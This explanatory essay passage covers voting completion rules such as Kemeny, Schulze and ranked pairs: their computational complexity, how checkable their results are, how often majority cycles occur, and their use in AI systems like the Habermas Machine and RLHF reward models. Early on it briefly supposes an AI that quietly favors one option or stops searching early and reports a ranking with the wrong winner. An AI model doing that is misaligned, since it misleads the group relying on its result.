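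Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete. For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. If an AI wrongly reports BCDA as the Kemeny ranking of the 19 voters, anyone can refute it with ABCD, which has one fewer disagreement. No single ranking can prove that ABCD is correct, however. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt, some correct Kemeny rankings have no short proof of any kind.

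A group that asks an AI for a Kemeny ranking of many options can count the ranking's pairwise disagreements with the voters, but in general it can't easily check that no other ranking has fewer. An AI that favored one option, or that stopped searching too early, could therefore report a nearly optimal ranking with the wrong option on top, and the group might never notice.

The difficulty of computing a Kemeny ranking does not hinder dishonest voters in the same way. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra point out that a coalition that wants a particular Kemeny ranking can do no better than submit that ranking. Working out whether this will succeed is still coNP-complete, but the coalition can vote that way without knowing the answer.

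Many cases do have a short proof that a ranking is optimal, and the group can ask the AI for one. In the 19-voter example, every ranking must reverse at least one arrow in the cycle A to B to D to A, and at least one in the cycle A to C to D to A. The proof assigns a weight of 5 to the first cycle and 2 to the second, and each arrow gets the total weight of the cycles it belongs to. The arrow from D to A is in both cycles, so its weight is 7, which equals its margin. No other arrow's weight exceeds its margin. The margins that any ranking reverses must therefore add up to at least 5 + 2 = 7. ABCD reverses margins of exactly 7, so no ranking has a lower total. The group can check this in a minute without trusting whoever found the weights. In harder cases, even the best weights add up to less than the true minimum, and proving a ranking optimal requires further search.

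### Methods that work in practice

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of options grows. The table shows how quickly the amount of work grows for different methods.

| Options | Rankings | Subsets of options | Pairs of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 45 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 1 million | 190 |
| 30 | about 2.7 × 10³² | about 1.1 billion | 435 |
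| 100 | about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4,950 |

*Dynamic programming* works through subsets of the options instead of full rankings. The penalty for putting an option last in a subset depends on which options are above it, but not on their order. We can therefore find the lowest-penalty order of every small subset first and build up from there. By the last step for the 19-voter example, the program has already found the lowest-penalty order of every three options. Putting D last gives a penalty of 0 for ordering A, B and C, plus 7 for overruling the majority for D over A. The total is 0 + 8 = 8 with A last, 5 + 5 = 10 with C last, and 3 + 8 = 11 with B last, so the minimum is 7, with D last. For 20 options this takes about ten million steps, which a laptop handles easily. At 30 options the table of subsets has over a billion entries, and memory becomes the limit.

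*Integer programming* uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair of options to record which ranks higher, and constraints that forbid cycles of three. With 100 options, there are 4,950 variables and 323,400 constraints. The solver first allows fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the total disagreement that Kemeny's rule minimizes. If the solution contains fractions, the solver splits the problem into cases and repeats. The running time depends more on how badly the majorities conflict than on the number of options.

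Both methods become faster if we first settle the order of some pairs. All the options in the Smith set go above all the others, so a program can order the two groups separately. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) uses finer tests to find pairs that every Kemeny ranking must order the same way. Suppose a ranking of our four options put D above B. Moving B to just above D would gain 7 and lose at most 5, for passing A, so that ranking can't be optimal. The same reasoning puts C above D, because the margin of C over D is 5 and the margins of A and B over C add up to only 4. This reduces the 24 rankings to eight. A stronger version of the test also puts B above C, which leaves only four possible places for A.

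*Fixed-parameter algorithms* are fast when a particular measure of the profile is small, even if there are many options. Nadja Betzler and colleagues showed in 2009 that the average distance between two ballots is such a measure for Kemeny's rule, so its ranking can be computed quickly when the voters nearly agree. This doesn't help with voters like our 19, because any two of them disagree on an average of 2.9 of the six pairs, almost as many as two random rankings would.

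None of this is a practical obstacle for a group choosing among a handful of AI-drafted statements. The group can also check the result completely by having a second program go through all the rankings. The limits matter when dozens of options form one large cycle.

### Why an approximate ranking can change the winner

With very many options, a program may have to settle for a ranking that is good but perhaps not optimal. *Close and Sort* (2026) lists several families of methods for finding one, including random pivoting, orderings by score, and approximation schemes. For any fixed percentage the user chooses, an approximation scheme is guaranteed to find a ranking whose total is within that percentage of the minimum, in polynomial time. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found such a scheme for Kemeny's rule in 2007. Its running time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks, so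 it is mainly of theoretical interest.

Phung and Hamel compare the guarantees of simpler methods. Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat, produces a ranking with at most four times the minimum number of disagreements. Borda's rule, which ranks options by their total pairwise votes, produces one with at most five times the minimum. Phung and Hamel note that several of the usual approximations can fail to put a Condorcet winner first, although Copeland's rule always does. They extend Copeland's rule to cases where experts have fixed the order of some pairs in advance, keeping both the factor of four and a version of the Condorcet guarantee. They also describe a greedy method that found optimal rankings for a large share of their test cases but doesn't guarantee an optimal result.

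These guarantees do little to determine the winner. In the 19-voter example, the worst ranking is DCBA, with 64 disagreements, which is only 1.28 times the minimum of 50. A method guaranteed to stay within twice the minimum could therefore return any of the 24 rankings. Even a guarantee of at most 10% above the minimum would allow any option to win, since BCDA has 51 disagreements, CBDA has 52 and DABC has 55. Only a guarantee of less than 2% above the minimum would ensure that A comes first.

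Random pivoting shows how this happens. The method picks an option at random, puts everything that beats it above and everything that loses to it below, and repeats this within each part. If it picks A first, D goes above and B and C go below, and the result is DABC. If it picks B or C first, the result is ABCD, and if it picks D first, the result is BCDA. So A wins half the time, and B and D each win a quarter of the time. An AI that used this method could elect different options on different runs with the same ballots.

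The group can ask for a guarantee about the winner instead of the whole ranking. The program looks for the ranking with A on top that disagrees least with the voters' rankings, and for a lower bound on the total disagreement of any ranking with another option on top. If that bound is higher than the total disagreement of the best ranking it found with A on top, A is certainly the winner, even if the order of the other options remains uncertain.

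### The Schulze method and ranked pairs

The Schulze method needs only the strength of the strongest chain between any two options. The standard algorithm adapts the Floyd–Warshall method for shortest paths. It checks, for each option in turn, whether going through that option strengthens any chain. With *m* options this takes about *m*³ steps, and counting *n* ballots takes another *nm*². A thousand options and a thousand voters would need a few billion simple steps.

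Finding only the winner is faster still. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2021) gives an algorithm that takes about *m*² log⁴ *m* steps once the margins are known, and *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, 2026) reduces this to *m*² log *m*. There are about *m*² margins to read, so little room for improvement remains.

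Arora and colleagues pick an option at random, compute the strongest chains to and from it, and keep only the options that rank above it. They repeat this with the remaining options until one is left. In the 19-voter example, starting with A would leave B, C and D, then picking D would leave B and C, and picking B would leave C, the winner. Each search must still cover the whole margin graph, because the strongest chains can pass through options already dropped. C's strongest chain to B, for example, runs through D and A. For the same reason, the method doesn't give an equally fast way to rank all the options.

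Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2018), in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets*, showed that the Schulze method also divides well among many processors. Finding its winner is NL-complete, and problems in the class NL need very little memory and can be solved extremely quickly on parallel computers. When they ran the method on Spotify music charts with up to 18,400 options and 160 million arrows, it finished within minutes.

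Ranked pairs is also fast on an ordinary computer if we fix the order of equal margins in advance. But Csar and colleagues proved that finding its winner is P-complete, so parallel processing probably can't speed it up much. Whether we lock a majority can depend on every earlier decision, and they showed that a sequence of these decisions can simulate the evaluation of any logical formula built from standard connectives.

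Ranked pairs becomes harder to compute if we follow Tideman's original proposal and count every option that wins under at least one order of the equal margins. Markus Brill and Felix Fischer showed in 2012 that deciding whether an option is among these winners is NP-complete, and Bachmeier and colleagues found that 11 voters are enough for this. Equal margins are common. With 19 voters a margin can take only ten different values, and six options form 15 pairs, so some margins must be equal. An organization that wants to use ranked pairs with many options therefore needs to specify a tie-breaking order as part of the rule.

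Schulze and ranked pairs results are much easier to check than Kemeny results. We can confirm that C wins under Schulze by computing the strongest chains from C to each other option and back, which takes about *m*² steps. For ranked pairs, we can check a proposed ranking directly with Zavist and Tideman's chain test, even when margins are equal. We can therefore easily prove that an option can win under some tie-breaking order by presenting a suitable ranking, but it is hard to prove that an option can't win under any order.

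When there are many options, a group that can't inspect the AI's calculation has a good reason to prefer ranked pairs or the Schulze method, because their results are easier to check than Kemeny's. With only a few options, all three rules are easy to check.

### Lower bounds after October 2026

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, but it doesn't specify how slow an algorithm must be. For more precise limits, theorists usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses with at most three variables each can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. As Molter (2026) recounts in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, OpenAI released a faster algorithm on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released another later that month, either of which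 is enough to refute the hypothesis.

As a result, the argument for a lower bound on the time needed to compute Kemeny's rule no longer holds. Standard reductions lead from 3-SAT to feedback arc set and from there to Kemeny's rule without increasing the size much, so under the hypothesis any algorithm for the rule had to take time exponential in the number of options. Improvements on dynamic programming over subsets could only lower the base of the exponential, for example from 2 to 1.5. Molter recovers many similar bounds for other problems from a different assumption, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

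The new algorithms for 3-SAT don't affect the NP-hardness of Kemeny's rule or the results on naming a winner and checking a ranking. These results show that a fast algorithm for Kemeny's rule would make every problem in NP easy, which is true however long 3-SAT takes. The new algorithms are also far from polynomial. For a formula with *m* clauses, the exponent in the running time of Anthropic's algorithm is proportional to *m* divided by the square root of log *m*, which is only about 4.5 even for a million clauses.

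A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give one for Kemeny's rule. Firbas and Sorge (2026), in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*, studied a comparable problem, turning a network into separate, fully connected groups with as few changes as possible. They found an algorithm that the hypothesis had seemed to rule out, but they had to develop new techniques because translating the problem directly into a formula made the formula too long. They say their algorithm can't compete with older methods on inputs of practical size. They also note that feedback arc set in tournaments already had an algorithm whose running time is less than exponential in the number of reversed arrows, so the hypothesis had never ruled one out for that measure.

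In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other hypotheses that many lower bounds depended on, using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. One hypothesis concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero (3SUM), and the other finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network (APSP). These results might seem to affect the Schulze method, because strongest chains resemble shortest paths and the standard Schulze algorithm is an adapted shortest-path algorithm.

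The known lower bounds for the Schulze method rest on different assumptions. Sornat and colleagues showed that when there are about as many voters as options, computing all the margins from the ballots is exactly as hard as a matrix problem called Dominance Product. That problem is to count, for each row of one table and each column of another, the positions where the row's entry is no larger. They also showed that finding the Schulze winner from the ballots, by any method, is at least as hard as Dominating Pairs, a related yes-or-no problem. Researchers believe that both problems take at least about *m*²·⁵ steps. Refuting the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths would not by itself make either problem easier.

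In August 2026, the best known time for Dominance Product was still about *m*²·⁶⁹, according to *The Limits of Black-Box Reductions for All-Pairs Triangle Detection* (2026). *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (November 2026) still adapts the classical algorithms for it. The bounds for the Schulze method therefore appear to stand, but the main evidence for them is that nobody has found a faster algorithm in 30 years. The hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths had similar evidence until October.

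## How often a completion rule decides the result

The choice among Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method changes the winner only if no option beats all the others and the rules then pick different options. Both happen in the 19-voter example, but that example isn't typical. How often this happens depends heavily on who is voting and what they are voting on.

### Political elections and small polls

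Political elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) reports only two known exceptions among more than 300 American elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines several larger collections.

| Ballots | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
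| United States | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| CIVS online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26% |

The CIVS polls have far fewer voters than the American elections. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, while the elections averaged about 70,000 voters and five candidates. Exact ties are common with so few ballots, and an option that ties with one rival and beats the rest is not a Condorcet winner. The 26% therefore includes ties as well as cycles.

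The rate is probably low in politics because voters see the candidates in a similar way. Suppose everyone places the candidates on the same line from left to right and prefers those closer to their own position. Then nobody ranks the middle one of any three candidates last, because one of the outer two is always further away. But in a cycle of three, each candidate must come last of the three on some ballot. If one majority prefers X to Y and another prefers Y to Z, at least one voter belongs to both majorities and ranks Z last. The same argument applies to X and Y, so voters who share a line can't produce a cycle of three. Without ties, they can't produce a longer cycle either, because it would always include three candidates who form a cycle of their own.

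No such line fits the rankings of all 19 voters in our example. If one did, only the two options at its ends could come last on any ballot, but each of the four options comes last on at least one.

Real electorates fit a line only roughly. If *k* voters rank the middle of three candidates last, a cycle is possible, but two of its three majorities must have margins that add up to at most 2*k*. We should therefore expect cycles mainly in close contests, and both American cases were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the three margins were 557, 299 and 46.

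### A few labelers and many responses

Developers of language models often face the reverse situation, in which a few people judge many possible responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculated how often cycles arise in this situation. They did so partly because a reward model gives each response a single score and so can't represent a cycle.

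They use the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If A has weight 2 and B and C have weight 1 each, a labeler puts A first with probability 1/2 and submits the ranking ABC with probability 1/4. All labelers rank the responses independently, using the same weights. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that social choice theorists call impartial culture.

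Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three labelers and weights within fixed bounds, the probability of no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. The case of three equally weighted labelers shows why. Any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, and separate groups of three form cycles independently. If we divide 300 responses into 100 such groups, the chance that none of them has a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

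The probability of a Condorcet winner also goes to zero, but much more slowly. With *m* labelers and *n* responses, it shrinks like

*n*^(1 − *m*/⌈*m*/2⌉),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈*m*/2⌉ is half of *m*, rounded up. For three labelers, ⌈3/2⌉ is 2 and the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so the probability falls like 1/√*n*. Four times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about half as likely.

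This exponent comes from the condition for winning. With three labelers, a response wins only if no rival ranks above it on two ballots. If it is in place *p* on one ballot and place *q* on another, about *pq*/*n* rivals rank above it on both. To keep this number below one for every pair of ballots, the response must be roughly in the top √*n* places on all three. The probability of this is about (1/√*n*)³ for a given response, and there are *n* responses, so the chance that one of them wins is about *n* × *n*^(−3/2) = *n*^(−1/2). With equal weights, a more exact calculation puts the chance of a winner at about 26% for 100 responses, 9% for 1,000 and 3% for 10,000.

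More labelers make the decline steeper. The exponent is −2/3 for five labelers and approaches −1 for large odd numbers of labelers. Sauermann found this rate in 2022 for equal weights and odd numbers of voters, and Liu and colleagues extended it to unequal weights.

### A cycle somewhere and a cycle at the top

With three labelers, 100 responses and equal weights, about 9,000 of the 161,700 possible groups of three responses form a cycle on average. An AI that needs a full ranking will almost certainly have to overrule some majorities. But about a quarter of the time, one response beats all the others, and an AI that needs only one response could then act without a completion rule.

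With only three responses, any majority cycle includes all three, so it is at the top. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of all ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle.

### How far the model applies

The theorems hold the number of labelers fixed while the number of responses grows. If we instead fix the responses and add labelers, the same model predicts that cycles disappear, as long as no two weights are equal. If one response has twice the weight of another, each labeler prefers it with probability 2/3. A majority of three labelers prefers it 74% of the time, and a majority of 101 labelers more than 99.9% of the time. With enough labelers, every majority favors the response with the larger weight, so the majorities form a ranking. The model therefore predicts cycles when there are few labelers and many responses, such as three people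 comparing 10,000 texts.

The theorem also depends on the bounds on the weights. Because no response can be more than a fixed number of times as attractive as another, even a clear favorite's share of the total weight shrinks toward zero as the number of responses grows. If one response is correct and thousands are wrong, the correct one may have as much weight as all the others combined, and the theorem is then of little use.

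The independence assumption is harder to defend. Liu and colleagues relax it by letting some labelers rank the responses in any way, even in coordination with each other. The probability of a Condorcet winner still goes to zero if more than ⌈*m*/2⌉ of the *m* labelers follow the model, which allows one exception among five labelers and none among three. If most labelers share a standard, such as factual accuracy, the majority no longer behaves as the model assumes.

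Structured disagreement can also create cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of a language model's performance, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters that rank the models. In tests of knowledge of many academic subjects, majority votes among three measures often formed cycles, including one among GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. But the paper counts a subject as having a cycle if any of the 20 possible sets of three measures gives one among any three models, so the result doesn't show that a typical set produces a cycle.

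### Measured cycles in judgments of text

Most of the measured cycle rates for text come from language models acting as judges, which developers use in place of human labelers. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three texts. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the rate ranged from about 2% to 9%, depending on the method, when judges compared texts directly. It was close to zero when they scored each text separately and the researchers compared the scores.

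These rates describe one judge's inconsistency, not disagreement within a group, although the two may be related. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may use different orderings at different times, each consistent on its own, so that pooling its answers creates cycles, as pooling the votes of a small group can.

Cycles also make it risky to rank models by how well they do against a single opponent, as *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns. In the 19-voter example, the option that looks best changes from D to B when we compare everything with D instead of A.

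Comparable rates for groups of people are scarce. To detect a majority cycle, researchers need several people to compare the same three responses, but preference datasets often record only one person's choice between two. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), for instance, compiled 1.3 million human judgments, each of which shows only which of two answers to a question people preferred. Some developers also remove cycles from their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. This may be sensible if the cycles are mistakes, but the cleaned data can't be used to estimate how often people really disagree in this way.

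### How often the rules then disagree

In Todd and Volić's 16 elections without a Condorcet winner, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax chose the same candidate in 14, and the other two involved ties. Some of this agreement is to be expected. When the Smith set has only three members, as in Minneapolis and Oakland, ranked pairs and the Schulze method must choose the same candidate if they measure majorities in the same way, and Kemeny's rule must also choose that candidate if they use margins.

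Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the Minneapolis winner under all three rules they tested, but by the margins they print, the winner should be Arab, whose only defeat was by 15 votes. They may have measured each majority by the number of votes on the winning side rather than by the margin, which can change the result when voters leave candidates unranked.

For larger cycles, Schulze ran a million cases for each number of options. Each case had a cycle through all the options, so that none could be ruled out, and the remaining majorities and the order of their strengths were random.

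| Options in the cycle | Schulze and ranked pairs elect the same option |
|---|---|
| 4 | 87% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 7% |

So the disagreement in the 19-voter example is unusual even among four-option cycles. But the simulation probably exaggerates disagreement when there are many options, because real options differ in general appeal and the weaker ones usually fall outside the Smith set. The simulation also leaves out Kemeny's rule, whose winner depends on the sizes of the margins, not just their order.

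*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) compared Kemeny's rule with a faster approximation on 865 profiles from PrefLib, a public archive of real rankings. On average, the two rankings differed on between 0% and 4.3% of pairs, depending on the setup. With ten options, 4.3% is about two pairs out of 45. That is a small difference for a full ranking, but it could change the winner if one of those pairs is the top two options.

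*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement when it compared 72 methods for ranking 20 models by their answers to competition mathematics problems. The average correlation with a ranking by accuracy was 0.93 to 0.95, which corresponds to roughly six of the 190 pairs of models in a different order. The largest deviations came from a few voting rules, including versions of minimax. This was an easy test for completion rules, however. If each attempt at a problem is a ballot that separates the models that solved it from those that failed, the margin between two models is the difference in their total scores, so the majorities can't form a cycle.

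*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that, for nearly every pair of voting rules it compared, average agreement on the winner was 0.27 to 0.48 lower in profiles without a Condorcet winner than in profiles with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of those rules are not completion rules, so the drop doesn't measure disagreement among Kemeny, Schulze and Ranked Pairs.

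### What is at stake in each setting

In a mass election, the choice among the three rules hardly ever matters. Only 16 of the 1,936 political and professional elections in Todd and Volić's data lacked a Condorcet winner, and apart from ties, the rules they compared agreed on all 16.

The choice of rule matters more for a small committee. Schulze's simulations, applied to the 26% of CIVS polls without a Condorcet winner, imply that ranked pairs and the Schulze method would elect different options in about 3% of all polls if every top cycle had four options, and in 11% if every one had ten. The true figure is probably nearer 3%, since many cycles have only three options, though ties could raise it. For a committee that votes every week, the choice of rule might therefore change one or two results a year.

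When an AI chooses among thousands of texts using three labelers' judgments, the completion rule could determine the result almost every time. With 10,000 equally good texts, the Luce model gives a 97% chance that there is no Condorcet winner, and in simulations the rules rarely agree on cycles of even 200 options. But if the texts are equally good, it matters less which one wins. The greater concern is texts that differ in ways people care about and disagree on, and nobody has measured how often the rules diverge for those.

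A developer can measure how often the choice of rule changes the result by running all three rules on past ballots and counting how often the winners differ. If they differ often, *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to choose a rule. Its method splits the voters at random into two halves, applies each rule to both, and selects the rule whose two rankings differ least on average. This favors rules that depend less on who happened to vote, but many voters could still reject a stable ranking. The developer should still fix the list of rules before seeing the ballots.

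## How completion rules are built into AI systems

Developers can build voting into an AI system in two ways. The system can hold a vote each time it has to choose an output, which requires someone to pick a voting rule. Or developers can combine people's judgments during training, which gives the model a fixed score for every possible response. This training acts as a voting rule even if nobody chose one.

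### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure:

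1. Up to five participants each write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. A reward model, which is a smaller language model that outputs scores, predicts how each participant would rank the 16 statements, based on that person's opinion.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and keeps one statement.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
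6. The participants write critiques of the winner. The system uses these to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues write in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the participants rank four statements in step 5. They object that the Schulze method can override minorities.

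Tessler and colleagues wanted a clone-independent rule so that very similar statements would not split the vote. This is a good reason to avoid Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule, since Delemazure found exact clones in more than a third of the profiles from this project. But ranked pairs is also clone independent, so this is not a reason to choose the Schulze method over it.

With five voters, the choice between these rules also matters less than one might expect. In a cycle of three options, the three majorities add up to at most twice the number of voters, or ten votes here. Each majority needs at least three votes, so at least two of them are 3–2. When the Smith set contains three statements, there is therefore no single weakest majority, and Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all leave at least two statements tied for first, so the tie-breaking procedure determines the winner.

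The study had 5,734 participants, all adults living in the UK. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

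The researchers also measured how divided each group was by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side of an issue from the share on the larger side. This difference grew by an average of about eight percentage points after groups used the machine. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 200 people and found similar results.

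An analysis of the texts suggests that minorities influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the groups' approval. But the simulated election includes both the predicted rankings and the rule that combines them, so the results do not show that the Schulze method was the right choice. Another rule might have worked just as well.

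### Counting predicted ballots

The vote on 16 statements counts ballots that a language model predicted, not ballots that participants cast. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) note in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that language models in systems like this one both write the statements and infer the ratings that decide among them. The participants' own vote limits the harm from a wrong prediction, since they can rank a bad statement last, but they can't choose a statement that the simulated vote has already removed.

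In 2019, Anson Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules tend to give the same result on predicted ballots as on the true ones. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the true ranking, and that small rearrangements are more likely than large ones. They proved that Borda's rule is robust to such errors and that no majority-consistent rule is, so Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method are not robust.

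The 19-voter example shows why. Suppose a model predicts the ballots of 19 million people who vote in the same proportions, so that chance errors average out. The model orders two options correctly 59% of the time if they are neighbors on the true ballot, 64% if they are two places apart, and 70% if they are three places apart. These figures fit the pattern of errors that Kahng and colleagues assumed.

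| Majority | True margin (millions) | Margin in the predicted ballots (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| B over D | 7 | 0.90 |
| D over A | 7 | 0.15 |
| A over B | 5 | 0.24 |
| C over D | 5 | 0.68 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.19 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.18 |

All the margins shrink, but D's margin over A goes from joint largest to smallest. The model makes the most mistakes on candidates that a voter ranks next to each other and the fewest on candidates at opposite ends of the ballot. Of the 13 million voters who prefer D to A, 11 million rank the two next to each other, while the six million who prefer A put them at opposite ends.

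All three completion rules now overrule the majority for D over A and return ABCD. The winner changes from C to A under the Schulze method and from B to A under ranked pairs, while Kemeny's rule already elected A. Borda's rule elects B on both the true and the predicted ballots. Adding voters doesn't help, because the errors consistently favor one side.

A designer therefore has to weigh robustness to this kind of prediction error, which favors Borda's rule, against protection from clones, which favors the Schulze method and ranked pairs. For a system that writes its own options, I think protection from clones is probably worth more, but this depends on how accurate the predictions are. The designer could find out how much the errors matter by having the reward model predict rankings of the four statements that participants rank themselves, then comparing the winners under the predicted and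 actual rankings.

Real prediction errors may also be worse for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may misjudge people who write in nonstandard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. The system could also use a range of possible rankings for each person instead of its single best guess. Training data matters too, since their small reward model, trained on rankings from earlier participants, did better than a much larger general-purpose model.

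### Reward models as voting rules

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to labelers' choices, and a language model then learns to write responses X with a high score *r*(X). Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers X to Y depends only on the difference between the two scores:

*P*(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(Y) − *r*(X)))

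Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing the sum of log(1 + e^(*r*(Y) − *r*(X))) over every choice of X over Y. A quantity that training minimizes, such as this sum, is called a loss.

Because scores can't represent a cycle, training on cyclic majorities must overrule at least one of them or leave some responses tied.

The fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as Borda's rule if labelers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank responses by how many wins they had, and a response's number of wins is its Borda score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, credit this result to Anand Siththaranjan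 and colleagues.

For the 19-voter example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.08 for B, 0.03 for A and C, and −0.13 for D, so B comes first. With these scores, the model predicts that 46% of voters prefer D to A, but 68% do. Someone who saw only the scores would not know that the voters' preferences form a cycle.

A reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't give every response the score that would fit best. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can violate majority consistency (which they call pairwise majority consistency) even when some choice of weights would produce the majority ranking. The trained model can even score X below Y when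 every voter prefers X.

The proof uses three responses with two features each: X has (2, 1), Y has (1, 1) and Z has (0, 0). There are two groups of voters. The larger group judges a response by the sum of its features, so it ranks the responses XYZ. The smaller group wants as little of the first feature as possible, so it ranks them ZYX. The best-fitting scores put Y exactly halfway between X and Z, and a linear model can do this only by giving the second feature no weight.

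Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response, which hardly changes the weights. The copy of Z has slightly less of the first feature but enough more of the second that both groups prefer it to Z. The model gives the second feature almost no weight, so it scores the copy lower. The larger group forms the majority on every pair, so the model also fails to reproduce the majority ranking. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method would all put the copy above Z.

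A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that both failures can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. A neural network with suitably limited weights and one hidden layer, of any fixed width of at least two, can also give the lower score to a response that every voter prefers.

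The voters in the paper are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which some developers use to guide comparisons. The failure to respect unanimous preferences then means that a response can score higher than one that is both more helpful and less harmful. Unanimous preferences are common with only a few principles, so the failure matters more than it would with hundreds of labelers, who rarely all agree.

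Hollender and Kraiczy show that choosing the comparisons carefully can make a linear model respect unanimous preferences. Under some further assumptions, it does so if the compared responses differ by equal amounts and in every direction equally often. Even then, the model can fail to reproduce a majority ranking.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails these conditions. They argue that developers usually pay for only one label per pair, because a second would double the cost. They prove that if each pair has exactly one label and the model can give each response any score, standard training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first.

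This follows from the link to Borda's rule. With one label per pair, a response's Borda score is the number of other responses it beats, so a response that beats all the others gets the highest score. If the labels form a ranking, the scores put the responses in the same order. If three responses form a cycle, each has one win, so all three get the same score.

But the "majority" here is the one person who labeled the pair. If we picked a random voter from the 19-voter example to label each of the six pairs, the chance that all six labels would match the true majorities is only about 6%. The model would follow the labels correctly, but the labels would probably misrepresent the group. In a procedure OpenAI described in 2022, a labeler ranks four to nine responses to the same prompt. If nobody else ranks those responses, the model learns one person's order rather than the result of a vote.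 I therefore don't think this result answers the concern about groups that disagree.

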